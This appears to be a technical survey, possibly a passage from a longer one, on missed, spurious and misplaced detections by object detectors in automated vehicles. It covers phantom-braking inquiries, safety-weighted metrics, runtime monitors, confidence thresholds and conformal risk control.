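In other cases, vehicles brake with nothing in front of them. In May 2023 NHTSA opened an inquiry into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of such automatic braking. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a travel lane. The inquiry was still active in late 2026, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*. Truckers told regulators that things such as guardrails on bends and shadows from overpasses set off the brakes.

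NHTSA had opened a similar inquiry in February 2022, after 354 complaints about "phantom braking" in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. None of the complaints is about a missed object, but they don't prove that a detector reported a spurious one either, because drivers know that the car braked but not why. The car might have braked for a shadow detected as an object, or for a real car that the system placed in the wrong lane.

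In May 2025 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled 1,212 vehicles for a software update because they could run into gates, chains and similar barriers. Such collisions look like the result of misses, since a detector can overlook a thin chain. But the recall alone does not establish that cause, because a planner can also misjudge a gate that the detector has found.

### Dangerous and safe failures

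Safety engineers call a failure dangerous if it stops a protective function from acting when needed, and safe if it makes the function act without need. For automatic braking, a miss is a dangerous failure and a spurious detection is a safe one. A badly placed box can be dangerous if it makes the object seem further away, or safe if it makes the object seem closer.

*Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2023) describes a related conflict between safety (the absence of catastrophic consequences) and reliability (the continuity of correct service). A detector that reports almost everything misses few objects, but it keeps interrupting the vehicle's journey.

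Whether unwarranted braking is safe depends on the traffic behind. Suppose one car is following another at 50 km/h, and the car in front brakes to a halt for an object that does not exist. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars need a gap of at least 21 metres to avoid a collision. A truck that has stopped in a motorway lane is also an obstacle for everyone behind it.

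Unwarranted braking caused by spurious detections can also lead to late or missed braking for real objects, because drivers and engineers try to prevent it. A driver who is tired of it may switch the system off. The 2016 Tesla had a menu setting for this, though emergency braking came back on each time the car was started. Engineers make the system slower or harder to trigger, and Uber's one-second delay is the clearest example. NHTSA also notes that the classifiers in the Tesla and its competitors were designed to avoid false braking. It quotes a 2011 research report that gave the risk of false activation as one reason for leaving crossing traffic out of emergency braking.

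Stopping is usually harmless for a slow ground robot, but a spurious obstacle that persists in a doorway can prevent it from finishing its task. A drone with little battery left or an aircraft about to land cannot simply stop and wait.

### The US rule on automatic emergency braking

Regulators have to guard against both errors. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) describes the US standard, FMVSS 127, which will require all new light vehicles to have forward collision warning and automatic braking for vehicles and pedestrians. The standard includes tests in which the car must brake and tests that limit false activations, according to *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (Jacob, 2026).

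In the hardest braking test, a car travelling at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) must stop without touching the vehicle ahead. Shepardson (2025), in *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates*, reports that a carmakers' association called this requirement unrealistic and asked a court to overturn the rule. Stopping from 62 mph at 6 m/s² takes 64 metres, and every half second that the detector misses the vehicle adds 14 metres. At higher speeds, the car is no longer required to avoid contact, but the system must still intervene. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that this applies up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians.

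These tests measure whether the car brakes, not whether each bounding box is correct. A car can pass even if its detector misses the target in some frames, as long as it finds the target early enough. The standard also requires the vehicle to recognise certain malfunctions and alert the driver, but this is not the same as monitoring for missed objects, because a detector can overlook a pedestrian while all its hardware and software are running normally.

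Large carmakers have to comply by 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031, and the date for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. Jacob points out that the existing dates stand until NHTSA issues a final rule, though some trade publications reported the extension as settled. The agency's reason is relevant to missed objects: in its preliminary tests of 2025 models, the braking systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and said it further endangers road users.

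### Weighting each error by its danger

Average precision treats a missed car directly ahead in the same way as a missed car that is driving away. Ceccarelli and Montecchi's alternative, the Object Criticality Model, gives every object a weight κ between 0 and 1. It assumes that the vehicle and the object both keep their present velocities, and it uses three quantities:

- d, the distance between them now;
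- r, the closest distance they will reach;
- t, the time until they reach it.

Each quantity has a limit, Dmax, Rmax or Tmax, beyond which it no longer counts. The model turns each one into a score:

κd = max(0, 1 − (d/Dmax)²)

κr = max(0, 1 − (r/Rmax)²)

κt = max(0, 1 − (t/Tmax)²)

It then combines the three:

κ = 1 − (1 − κd)(1 − κr)(1 − κt)

κ is 1 if any of the three scores is 1, and 0 only if all three are 0. (Rønnestad and colleagues describe κ as a linear combination of the three scores, which does not fit this formula.) If the object is moving away or has the same velocity as the vehicle, κr and κt are set to 0. If its velocity is unknown, both are set to 1 as a precaution.

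Take limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, which Ceccarelli and Montecchi use in one of their examples, and a vehicle driving at 50 km/h with four cars around it:

| Car | κd | κr | κt | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, 25 m ahead and 3 m to the side | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| 20 m ahead, at the same speed | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 10 m behind and falling back | 0.89 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
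| 40 m behind and falling back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights replace the counts in precision and recall. Safety-weighted recall is the total weight of the detected objects divided by the total weight of the detected and missed objects. If the detector misses one of these four cars and estimates the others perfectly, its ordinary recall is 0.75 whichever car it misses, but its safety-weighted recall is 0.59 if it misses the parked car and 1 if it misses the car 40 metres behind.

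The example also shows a weakness in the weighting, because a close object gets a high weight whatever its direction of travel. Missing the car 10 metres behind, which is falling back, gives a recall of 0.64, almost as bad as missing the parked car ahead. The car 20 metres ahead gets a weight of only 0.56, although it could brake at any moment. Ceccarelli and Montecchi leave out acceleration because errors in estimating it would add too much noise.

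Badly placed boxes also affect the measure. For a detected object, the numerator uses a weight calculated from the detector's estimates of position and velocity, and the denominator uses one calculated from ground truth. A box that makes a car seem further away than it is therefore lowers the recall. A miss can go unnoticed in the recall if another car's box is placed too close, because that car's overestimated weight can offset the weight of the missed car.

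Reliability-weighted precision penalizes spurious detections. It is the true weight of the detected objects divided by the weight that the detector's estimates give to all reported objects, including the spurious ones. A spurious car just in front of the vehicle lowers it far more than one at the edge of the scene. Both measures have a maximum of 1. Ceccarelli and Montecchi plot one against the other and use the curve to calculate a "critical average precision", which replaces the ordinary average precision.

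The test covered nine detectors and 1,500 combinations of the three limits, using only cars in the nuScenes validation scenes. The ranking of the detectors differed from the ordinary ranking in 567 combinations when a detection had to lie within 0.5 metres of the true car, and in 1,425 when the radius was 4 metres. REG1.6 had the highest average precision at every radius, but it fell to fourth place with a radius of 2 metres and one set of limits.

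The differences in score were small. In that example, the new leader was ahead of REG1.6 by 0.891 to 0.884, and second, third and fourth place were only 0.0002 apart. Ceccarelli and Montecchi had also picked the combination from those that changed the ranking most. Critical average precision is generally higher than ordinary average precision because distant cars, which are harder to detect, count for less, so a higher figure does not mean that a detector is safe. Ceccarelli and Montecchi say that the analysis is not meant to prove safety, and they recommend choosing the limits to suit the vehicle's task before comparing detectors.

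Testers could use the weights of missed objects to decide which frames count as faulty when they evaluate a monitor. A missed car far behind the vehicle would then count less than one in its path. A vehicle cannot calculate these weights while driving.

It is less certain whether the model captures what matters to a planner. Rønnestad and colleagues combined the two weighted measures into one score and compared it with PKL. In scenes from which they had deleted detected cars, the correlation was about 0.33 to 0.35, and it rose to almost 0.6 when they kept only scenes with at most four cars. They concluded that the combined score and PKL both reflect safety, but from different perspectives, and recommend using them together.

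## Why does a monitor built for one error overlook the other?

The simplest monitors use only the detector's list of boxes. That list often contains evidence that a box is spurious or badly placed, but it contains very little information about an object that the detector missed.

### Two scenes with the same list

Suppose a car stops at the same junction on two evenings, and both times the detector reports two parked cars with the same positions and scores. On the first evening a pedestrian is standing at the kerb and the detector misses her. On the second evening nobody is there. A monitor that works only from the list receives the same input both times, so it has to give the same answer. If it raises no alarm, it overlooks the miss. If it raises one, the alarm on the second evening is false. A cleverer formula or more training data would not change this. (Two real lists rarely agree to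 the last decimal, but small differences help only if they have something to do with the pedestrian.)

The list of detections can still indicate how likely a miss is. A long list usually comes from a crowded street, where misses are more common. If 1,000 frames produce nearly the same list and 100 of them contain a miss, the monitor can learn that the risk is 10%, but it can't identify those 100 frames from the list alone. To do that, it needs an input that differs between frames with a miss and frames without one, such as the camera image, the detector's activations, other frames or another sensor.

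The list of detections alone does not show whether a detection is spurious, since a pedestrian box may cover a person in one scene and a poster in another. But a spurious box has a score, a size and a position that tend to differ from those of real objects, and it marks the part of the image that a more thorough check should examine. A missed pedestrian has no score and could be anywhere in the frame.

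In *Failing to Learn*, a study of a monitor for missed cars, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) call finding mistakes in unlabelled data an inherently ill-posed problem. They think it fair to assume that a detector already makes the most of a single image, in which case a monitor would need other frames or a second camera. That assumption seems too strong, because for most of the misses that Miller and colleagues examined on COCO, the detector had computed a well-placed box and then discarded or mislabelled it.

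### Knowing what ought to be there

A monitor can sometimes flag a possible miss without using the image if it has further information, such as a map and the car's position. If the map records a traffic light at a junction and the detector reports none, the detector may have missed it. The alarm can still be false, since a lorry may be hiding the light or workers may have removed it. Maps also cover only fixed objects, so this check can't catch missed pedestrians.

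The list of detections can itself hint at a miss. A bicycle in the middle of a lane usually has a rider, so a bicycle box with no person above it suggests that the detector missed one. But the bicycle may be strapped to the back of a car, and the list could be the same in both cases. Checking for a rider therefore improves the monitor's guess without making it certain. This kind of check also works only for objects that normally appear together, so it can't reveal a missed pedestrian who is crossing the road alone.

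### Classifiers and regressors for reported boxes

The detector's own confidence score is the simplest measure of whether a box is real. Detectors already discard boxes with low scores, but they also give high scores to some wrong boxes. *MetaDetect* (Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann, 2020) therefore trains a second, much smaller model to judge each reported box.

The method computes 46 features for every box, plus one for each target class. Some describe the box itself, such as its score, position, size and class probabilities. Others describe the candidate boxes that non-maximum suppression removed in favour of the reported box: how many there were, how much their scores and edges varied, and how closely they overlapped it. A real object usually produces many candidates, so a box with few is suspicious. For the detector YOLOv3 on KITTI, the number of candidates had a correlation of 0.71 with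 the true IoU, compared with 0.82 for the score.

Schubert and colleagues compare the boxes with ground truth and train two models on half of them. A classifier predicts whether a box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a real object, and a regressor predicts the IoU itself. Neither needs ground truth once trained. R² is the share of the variation in IoU that the prediction explains, and 1 is perfect. The results for YOLOv3 on the other half of the boxes were as follows.

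| Dataset and confidence threshold | AUROC, score alone | AUROC, MetaDetect | R², score alone | R², MetaDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.964 | 0.397 | 0.449 |
| KITTI, 0.1 | 0.960 | 0.972 | 0.714 | 0.777 |
| COCO, 0.5 | 0.806 | 0.898 | 0.232 | 0.279 |
| COCO, 0.1 | 0.913 | 0.951 | 0.493 | 0.591 |

The figures are better at the lower threshold, probably because the detector then reports many more boxes that are easy to recognise as wrong. The highest AUROC, 0.9993, comes from Faster R-CNN on KITTI with a threshold of 10⁻¹². The score alone reached 0.998 there, and the researchers suspect this detector had overfitted its training data.

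They also tried Monte Carlo dropout, a common way of measuring a network's uncertainty. It runs the network several times with random connections switched off and measures how much the output changes. Ten runs brought no consistent improvement. The outputs varied little between runs, so this result is weak evidence about dropout in networks that vary more.

Some of the classifier's apparent mistakes were labelling errors in the ground truth. It rated certain boxes as very likely real although they matched no labelled object, but the images show an object of the right class there.

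MetaDetect cannot assess a missed object because it computes its features from reported boxes, and a missed object has none. It does use deleted candidates, but only those that overlap a reported box, so it leaves out a single weak candidate over a missed pedestrian.

### Size and position checks

A monitor can also apply fixed rules to each box. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, mention a method by Kang and colleagues that sets constraints on the shape of predicted boxes.

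For example, with the camera from the previous section, a box whose lower edge is 50 pixels below the horizon belongs to an object 30 metres away. If the box is labelled "pedestrian" and is 200 pixels high, the pedestrian would be 6 metres tall, so the monitor could reject the box.

A detector that reports nothing passes every check of this kind, because there is no box that could break a rule.

### Badly placed boxes can pass the same checks

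A monitor can inspect a badly placed box as readily as a spurious one, but a badly placed box can be as dangerous as a missed object. The checks above catch some badly placed boxes and overlook others that matter.

In the previous section's example, a pedestrian's box ends 5 pixels too high, so the car brakes late. The pedestrian is 1.70 metres tall and the box implies a height of 1.72 metres, so it passes the size check. An accurate IoU regressor would also predict a good IoU for the box, 0.91. If the box ended 5 pixels too low, the IoU would be almost the same, 0.92, but the car would brake early.

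IoU is thus only loosely related to the danger. A regressor for the error in distance would be closer to what the vehicle needs. Even for IoU, the predictions are rough at ordinary thresholds. On KITTI at a threshold of 0.5, MetaDetect left more than half of the variation unexplained. (Another approach adds a margin to each box with a statistical guarantee, which the next section covers.)

### A monitor based on activation ranges

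Out-of-distribution monitors test whether an input differs from the training data, on the assumption that a network is less reliable on unfamiliar input. Many of these monitors read the detector's activations, so the argument about identical lists does not apply to them.

Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, built such a monitor for PolyYolo, a camera detector whose training data is Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. It works in four steps:

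1. Run the detector on 500 training images and record the activation of every neuron in one of the last layers.
2. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ for each neuron, and take μ − kσ to μ + kσ as its normal range. With k close to 2, about 95% of the values should fall inside if they follow a normal distribution.
3. For a new image, compute the share of neurons outside their normal range.
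4. Compare this share with the shares for 100 other Cityscapes images, the calibration set. The p-value is the fraction of calibration images with a share at least as high. Raise an alarm if it is below 5%.

For example, if 12% of the neurons are outside their range, and only 3 of the 100 calibration images have at least that many outside, the p-value is 0.03 and the monitor raises an alarm. By design, the monitor should flag about 5% of ordinary images.

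Hashemi and colleagues tested two layers on 100 images of each kind:

| Images | Alarms, last hidden layer | Alarms, the layer before it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Cityscapes images | 3 | 6 |
| Cityscapes with random noise, variance 0.02 | 7 | 9 |
| Cityscapes with random noise, variance 0.04 | 91 | 92 |
| Cityscapes with random noise, variance 0.06 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes with a weak adversarial attack | 65 | 61 |
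| KITTI | 100 | 100 |
| A2D2, another driving dataset | 100 | 100 |

(An adversarial attack changes the pixels in a way calculated to mislead the network.)

The second row is the most worrying for anyone who wants to catch misses. People can hardly see noise of this strength, but according to Hashemi and colleagues it causes a huge drop in the detection rate. The monitor flagged only 7 to 9 of the 100 images, barely more than without noise. They consider this noise less critical because the detector still finds large objects, but that doesn't help with a distant pedestrian, who appears small in the image.

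The monitor flagged every image in KITTI, although that dataset was also recorded from a car driving in a German city. The alarms show that the images differ from Cityscapes, but not that the detector made more errors on them.

The design also makes the monitor insensitive to a single missed pedestrian. An earlier version for image classifiers had a separate set of ranges for each class, but Hashemi and colleagues dropped these because a pedestrian may fill only a small part of a street image and influence only a small fraction of the neurons. For the same reason, a pedestrian appearing at the kerb would hardly change the share of neurons outside their range. Pedestrians are also common in the training data, so the presence of one is not unusual.

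### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches and not by how well it recognises unfamiliar input. They define a network's "model scope" as the set of inputs for which its answer is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the network's answer for the input x and Ω(x) is the true answer. The model scope depends on the network, whereas the familiarity of an input depends only on the training data. A novelty monitor can therefore raise an unnecessary alarm for an unfamiliar image that the network gets right, or fail to raise one for a familiar image that the network gets wrong.

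It is also hard to say where unfamiliar input begins. Guérin and colleagues brightened an image classifier's test images in steps, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Nothing in the images marks where they become unfamiliar. A monitor that rejected every image from the first step on would discard about four correct answers at that step for every wrong one.

Their main experiment measures how many errors a perfect novelty monitor would catch. They could simulate one easily because they knew which dataset each image came from. They tested two networks on three ordinary image datasets, each combined with nine sources of unfamiliar images (new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks), for a total of 54 combinations. For new classes, the median monitor recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of those cases the monitor missed more than 7% of the errors.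 For altered and attacked images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

A recall of 0.93 depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a classifier that is 93.7% accurate on familiar images processes 10,000 of them, along with 100 images of unknown classes. It makes 630 errors on the familiar images and is wrong about all 100 unknown ones. A perfect novelty monitor, which flags only the unknown images, catches 100 of the 730 errors, or 14%.

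Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, which ranked differently for detecting novelty than for detecting errors. Outside-the-Box was clearly the most likely to catch errors but did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images.

Even training data is not a safe reference for correct behaviour. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that the data often contains images the trained network gets wrong. One of Guérin and colleagues' networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When they fitted the Outside-the-Box monitor without such images, its average recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77 and its precision stayed at 0.68.

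These experiments used image classifiers, which give one answer per image. A detector has many more opportunities to be wrong about a familiar scene. Faster R-CNN, trained on COCO, missed 28.8% of the objects in COCO test images. If those images count as familiar, a perfect novelty monitor would flag none of these misses. Dario and colleagues call novelty detection at best "a rough proxy for actual model errors".

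### Novelty filters for single boxes

Some novelty monitors check each predicted box instead of the whole image. They are needed because a detector trained only on cars and pedestrians may confidently report an unfamiliar object as one or the other. *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that makes an emergency stop for a falsely detected pedestrian.

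The filter compares the activations behind each reported box with those behind familiar boxes. If they are far from even the nearest familiar activations, the filter replaces the box's class with the label "OoD", for out-of-distribution. It acts only when the detector has reported an object. The side of the trailer at Williston was unlike the vehicle images in the Tesla's training data, but such a filter would not have flagged it, because there would have been no box to check.

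He and colleagues also collected about 2,000 images of objects that resemble the target classes without belonging to them, and retrained the detector, a version of YOLOv10 for driving scenes, to treat these objects as background. They then counted the boxes it reported on two sets of about 1,000 images each. Neither set contains a target object, so every box is spurious.

| | Images with objects similar to the target classes | Images with other objects or none |
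|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 708 | 641 |
| With the filter | 297 | 290 |
| With retraining | 145 | 136 |
| With both | 78 | 83 |

Together, the filter and retraining removed 88% of the spurious boxes. Retraining alone achieved more than the filter alone.

This work also shows that tests of novelty monitors can easily go wrong. In a standard set of images that should contain no target objects, about 13% of the objects that detectors found belonged to a target class. Tests on these images penalized a detector for correctly reporting a car.

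More recent monitors often start from a reported box too. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* describes one that uses the box, its predicted class and an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to look for inconsistencies. It may be better than earlier monitors at recognising a strange object in a box, but it can only check objects that the detector has boxed.

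### How a filter can create misses

A filter that removes spurious boxes will sometimes remove a real object. He and colleagues set the threshold, as is usual, so that the filter keeps 95% of the detections on familiar images and rejects the other 5%. Their detector reports nearly 200,000 boxes on the 10,000 driving images used for testing, or about 20 per image, so the filter would reject about one per image. Some of the rejected boxes are spurious, but others belong to real objects.

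The losses are probably more common among objects that look unusual. He and colleagues found that birds with rare shapes or colours often received very high novelty scores, sometimes higher than those of most objects that were not birds. On a road, the equivalent might be a person in a bulky costume or someone carrying a large mirror. Such people may already be hard to detect, and the filter would be more likely to reject those the detector does find.

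If the planner still steers around objects labeled "OoD", the vehicle may avoid the person even though the class is wrong. If the planner ignores such objects, the filter has created a miss.

Retraining carries a similar risk, because it teaches the detector to treat more things as background. He and colleagues report that mean average precision fell by only one percentage point, but that figure combines precision and recall, so it does not measure how many more objects the detector missed.

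Badly placed boxes cause a further problem. The pedestrian's box described earlier, which is 40 pixels too far to the right, has an IoU of only 0.43, so MetaDetect's classifier is supposed to flag it. If the vehicle then discards the box, the planner no longer has a pedestrian to avoid, so even a perfect classifier would make the situation more dangerous. Ordinary scoring would count this as an improvement, because the spurious detection disappears and the pedestrian already counted as a miss. Keeping the box and treating its position as uncertain would be safer.

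### Monitors for misses overlook spurious boxes

A monitor built to catch missed objects can likewise overlook spurious detections. Ramanagopal and colleagues' monitor looks for places where a tracker or a second camera indicates a car but the detector reports none. It doesn't check whether the boxes the detector does report are correct, so a spurious car raises no alarm as long as it stays in the output.

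Spurious detections were left out deliberately. The detectors considered made far more misses than spurious detections, and test drivers notice spurious detections more easily because the vehicle stops or swerves for nothing.

Spurious boxes can also cause false alarms in a monitor of this kind. If the detector reports a nonexistent car in one frame but not in the next, the tracker may still predict a car there, and its absence looks like a miss. Faster R-CNN produced so many confident spurious detections that Ramanagopal and colleagues used only its boxes with scores above 0.98. A threshold of 0.5 was enough for the other two detectors.

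Monitors that learn from labelled frames can acquire the same blind spot through their labels. If researchers mark a frame as faulty only when it contains a miss, a frame in which the detector found everyone and also invented a car counts as sound. An alarm about that frame is then an error in training, so the monitor learns to ignore the invented car. Researchers could mark both kinds of frame as faulty, but an alarm would then no longer indicate whether to look for a missing object or to doubt a reported one. (A later section describes a monitor that checks for the parts of objects and can handle both errors.)

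### The case for box-level and novelty monitors

Box-level and novelty monitors are still useful because they need fewer resources than a second sensor or a second detector. MetaDetect uses numbers the detector has already computed, and Hashemi and colleagues' monitor needs one set of range checks per image. Neither requires changes to a trained detector, which helps a manufacturer that buys one from a supplier.

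Monitors built for spurious detections also catch real errors. The filter by He and colleagues removed more than half of the spurious boxes on unfamiliar images without any retraining, and MetaDetect recognised false boxes better than the confidence score did in every test. This is useful even if the monitor never finds a missed pedestrian, because a false box can make a vehicle brake unnecessarily, which is dangerous in traffic.

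Unfamiliar input sometimes coincides with misses. In the example from Hashemi and colleagues, PolyYolo detected nothing correctly once the noise variance reached 0.04, and their monitor flagged more than 90 of 100 images at that level. If a camera fails in this way, an alarm about the whole image is enough for the vehicle to slow down, even if the alarm doesn't identify the missed objects. Unusual viewpoints can also coincide with misses, as in the iCubWorld images.

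Misses are hard to predict in ordinary frames, where the weather is good and the camera works but the detector overlooks one person. In some tests, confidence and novelty scores predicted these misses little better than chance, as a later section reports.

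## Can a lower confidence threshold prevent misses?

Many missed objects had a well-placed box that scored too low, and lowering the confidence threshold can recover them. The extra boxes rank below the existing ones and leave them unchanged, so no hit becomes a miss. A lower threshold does not bring back boxes that non-maximum suppression deleted, because the higher-scoring boxes that suppressed them remain. It also adds spurious detections, usually more for each additional hit than for the one before.

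### The price of each extra hit

Suppose testers run a detector on 100 images containing 200 pedestrians and count hits and spurious boxes at five thresholds. (The numbers are invented to show the usual pattern.)

| Threshold | Found | Missed | Spurious boxes | Recall | Precision | Extra spurious boxes per extra hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 120 | 80 | 6 | 60% | 95% | – |
| 0.5 | 150 | 50 | 20 | 75% | 88% | 0.5 |
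| 0.3 | 170 | 30 | 90 | 85% | 65% | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 180 | 20 | 600 | 90% | 23% | 51 |
| 0.01 | 186 | 14 | 5,000 | 93% | 4% | 733 |

Each row is one point on the detector's precision-recall curve. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 finds 30 more pedestrians and adds only 14 spurious boxes. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 finds six more pedestrians and adds 44 spurious boxes to every image. If the last 14 pedestrians have no fitting candidate, the detector will miss them at any threshold.

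A real detector's curve can end just as steeply. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) reports on a detector for finding nodules in lung scans. When the test included every nodule marked by at least one doctor, the detector found 89.7% of them with 47 spurious detections per scan under one way of choosing the threshold, and 90.7% with 118 under a more permissive one. When the test included only nodules marked by at least three doctors, the detector reached 91% recall with about two spurious detections per scan.

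How far to lower the threshold depends on how many spurious boxes one would accept to avoid one miss. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, call this number λ and derive a rule from it. If a box has a probability p of being real, keeping it adds 1 − p spurious detections on average. Discarding it adds p misses on average, which are as bad as λp spurious detections. The detector should therefore keep the box if p is at least 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 9, it should keep every box with a probability of at least 10%, and if λ is 99, every box with a probability of at least 1%.

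Confidence scores are not reliable probabilities, so Taylor and colleagues estimate p with a second model, which they trained on 21,831 labelled driving frames. Fog made these estimates less accurate. In images of real fog, 17% of the boxes with estimates near a cut-off of 9.1% were correct, so the rule would discard some boxes it should keep. Much of the evaluation is planned but not yet done.

### The same threshold in rain and fog

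Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, tested how well a fixed threshold works when the weather changes. They ran a traffic-sign detector on Belgian street images containing 2,162 signs, then on copies with rain or fog added by software. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 25% of the signs in the normal images, 50% in rain and 60% in fog. To bring the miss rate in rain or fog back to about 25%, the researchers had to accept every box the detector proposed. The threshold for the Belgian images also didn't suit a set of German ones. They concluded that tuning the threshold was not enough and built a separate monitor for missed signs, which the next section describes.

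This is an early result from an older detector, and simulated fog may differ from real fog, but later work is consistent with it. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2023 test of a version of Faster R-CNN whose thresholds were tuned on one set of driving images. On a different set, the detector missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of its boxes were wrong.

### Conformal risk control

Developers can also calculate the threshold from labelled images. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule that keeps the expected miss rate below a limit of the user's choice. It needs a calibration set, which is a set of labelled images that the developers did not use for training, and the following quantities:

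- n, the number of calibration images;
- λ, the setting to choose, where a larger value is more permissive (here λ is 1 minus the confidence threshold, and not the price of a miss);
- R(λ), the empirical risk, here the share of objects missed in each calibration image, averaged over the images;
- B, the worst possible loss for one image, which is 1 if the detector misses everything;
- α, the limit.

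The rule takes the smallest λ, and so the most selective setting, for which

n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 calibration images, B = 1 and a limit of 5%, the condition is 0.999 R(λ) + 0.001 ≤ 0.05, so the empirical risk R(λ) can be at most about 0.049. The developers start with a high threshold and lower it until the average miss rate on the calibration images falls to 4.9%.

The limit is lowered from 5% to 4.9% to allow for the next image, whose loss is unknown. An average loss of 5% over 1,000 images permits a total loss of 50. The rule counts the new image as a complete miss, with a loss of 1, which leaves 49 for the 999 calibration images. With 99 calibration images, the limit on the empirical risk falls to 4.0%. With 19, the detector may not miss anything in them, and with fewer than 19, no threshold qualifies.

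To prove this, suppose someone had also labelled the new image and picked the highest threshold at which the average miss rate over all 1,000 images was at most 5%. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected miss rate is also at most 5%. The actual rule uses the worst possible miss rate for the new image, so its threshold is never higher than that one. Lowering the threshold never adds misses, so the limit still holds. The proof applies to any detector, regardless of how it works or how good it is.

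Under mild conditions, the expected miss rate is also at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which is 4.8% in the example, so the rule is not much stricter than α requires.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on a network that marks polyps in images of the gut, using 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test images, an average of 9.87% of polyp pixels were missed, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits must have exceeded 10%, partly because each had only 781 test images. The guarantee applies to the average over all possible calibration sets, so a manufacturer with a single set could still exceed the limit.

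The limit also applies to the average share of objects missed per image, which can differ greatly from the share of all objects missed. Suppose nine images contain one pedestrian each, and the detector finds them all. A tenth image contains 21 pedestrians, and the detector misses 10 of them. The average miss rate per image is 4.8%, although the detector missed a third of the 30 pedestrians.

### Margins for badly placed boxes

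In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) extend the method to location and class. Their procedure, SeqCRC, first sets the confidence threshold, then calculates a margin to add to every box and a list of possible classes for each. They calibrated it on 2,500 COCO images and tested it on another 2,500, with a limit of 2% for the threshold step and 5% each for location and class.

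The threshold step counts boxes without checking where they are. If an image contains five objects and the detector reports four boxes, the loss is 0.2. If it reports five boxes, the loss is zero, even if none of them contains an object. This step alone therefore doesn't limit the number of missed objects. SeqCRC considers location only afterwards, when it pairs each real object with the nearest reported box and enlarges the boxes until they cover the objects well enough.

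With the detector DETR, the best configurations reported 19 to 26 boxes per image, depending on how the loss counted them. The boxes had to grow by 6% in width and height to cover about 95% of the objects' area on average, and by 58% to enclose about 95% of the objects completely. The measured errors were 5.1% and 4.9%, close to the limit.

The pedestrian box that was 40 pixels too far to the right needs 40 more pixels on the left to cover the pedestrian. If the method adds the same margin on every side, the box grows from 100 by 200 pixels to 180 by 280. It then contains her completely, but its IoU with the true box falls from 0.43 to 0.40. Ordinary scoring still counts this as a miss, but a planner that keeps clear of the whole box will avoid her.

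A fixed margin in pixels is too large for distant objects. With the camera used in earlier examples, moving the lower edge of a box down by 40 pixels would make a pedestrian 30 metres away seem to be 17 metres away, and the car might brake unnecessarily. Andéol and colleagues therefore also test margins proportional to the size of the box. Other methods calculate a separate margin for each edge. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that the usual correction for this divides the permitted error by four, so a limit of 10% for the whole box leaves 2.5% for each edge. The correction is safe but tends to make the boxes larger than necessary.

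SeqCRC can also meet its limits for an object that the detector missed, by making another object's box less precise. The effect depends on how it pairs objects with boxes:

| Pairing | Growth in width and height (1 = none) | Possible classes per box |
|---|---|---|
| By position | 1.06 | 44 |
| By class score | 15.2 | 1.0 |
| By a mixture of the two | 1.40 | 8.7 |

Suppose the detector reports a bus and misses a pedestrian standing in front of it. Pairing by position matches her with the bus's box, which already covers her, but that box's list of classes must then include "person". Pairing by class may match her with a detected person across the street, whose box must then become much larger to cover her. This probably explains much of the contrast in the table. A planner can do little with a box that might contain any of 44 kinds of object, or with one that fills the image.

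Andéol and colleagues also report that the detector YOLOv8x needs much larger margins than DETR, but this may be due to a software fault. When Taylor and colleagues repeated four of the YOLOv8x experiments with the official code, the number of boxes and the class lists were close to the published values, but the boxes grew much less, by a factor of 1.30 instead of 3.87 in one case and 1.24 instead of 4.54 in another. They suspect the code misplaces boxes when it processes images of different sizes together. Processing eight images at a time raised the factor from 1.24 to 4.70, but they checked this with only one configuration and 300 test images. The fault would not affect the DETR results.

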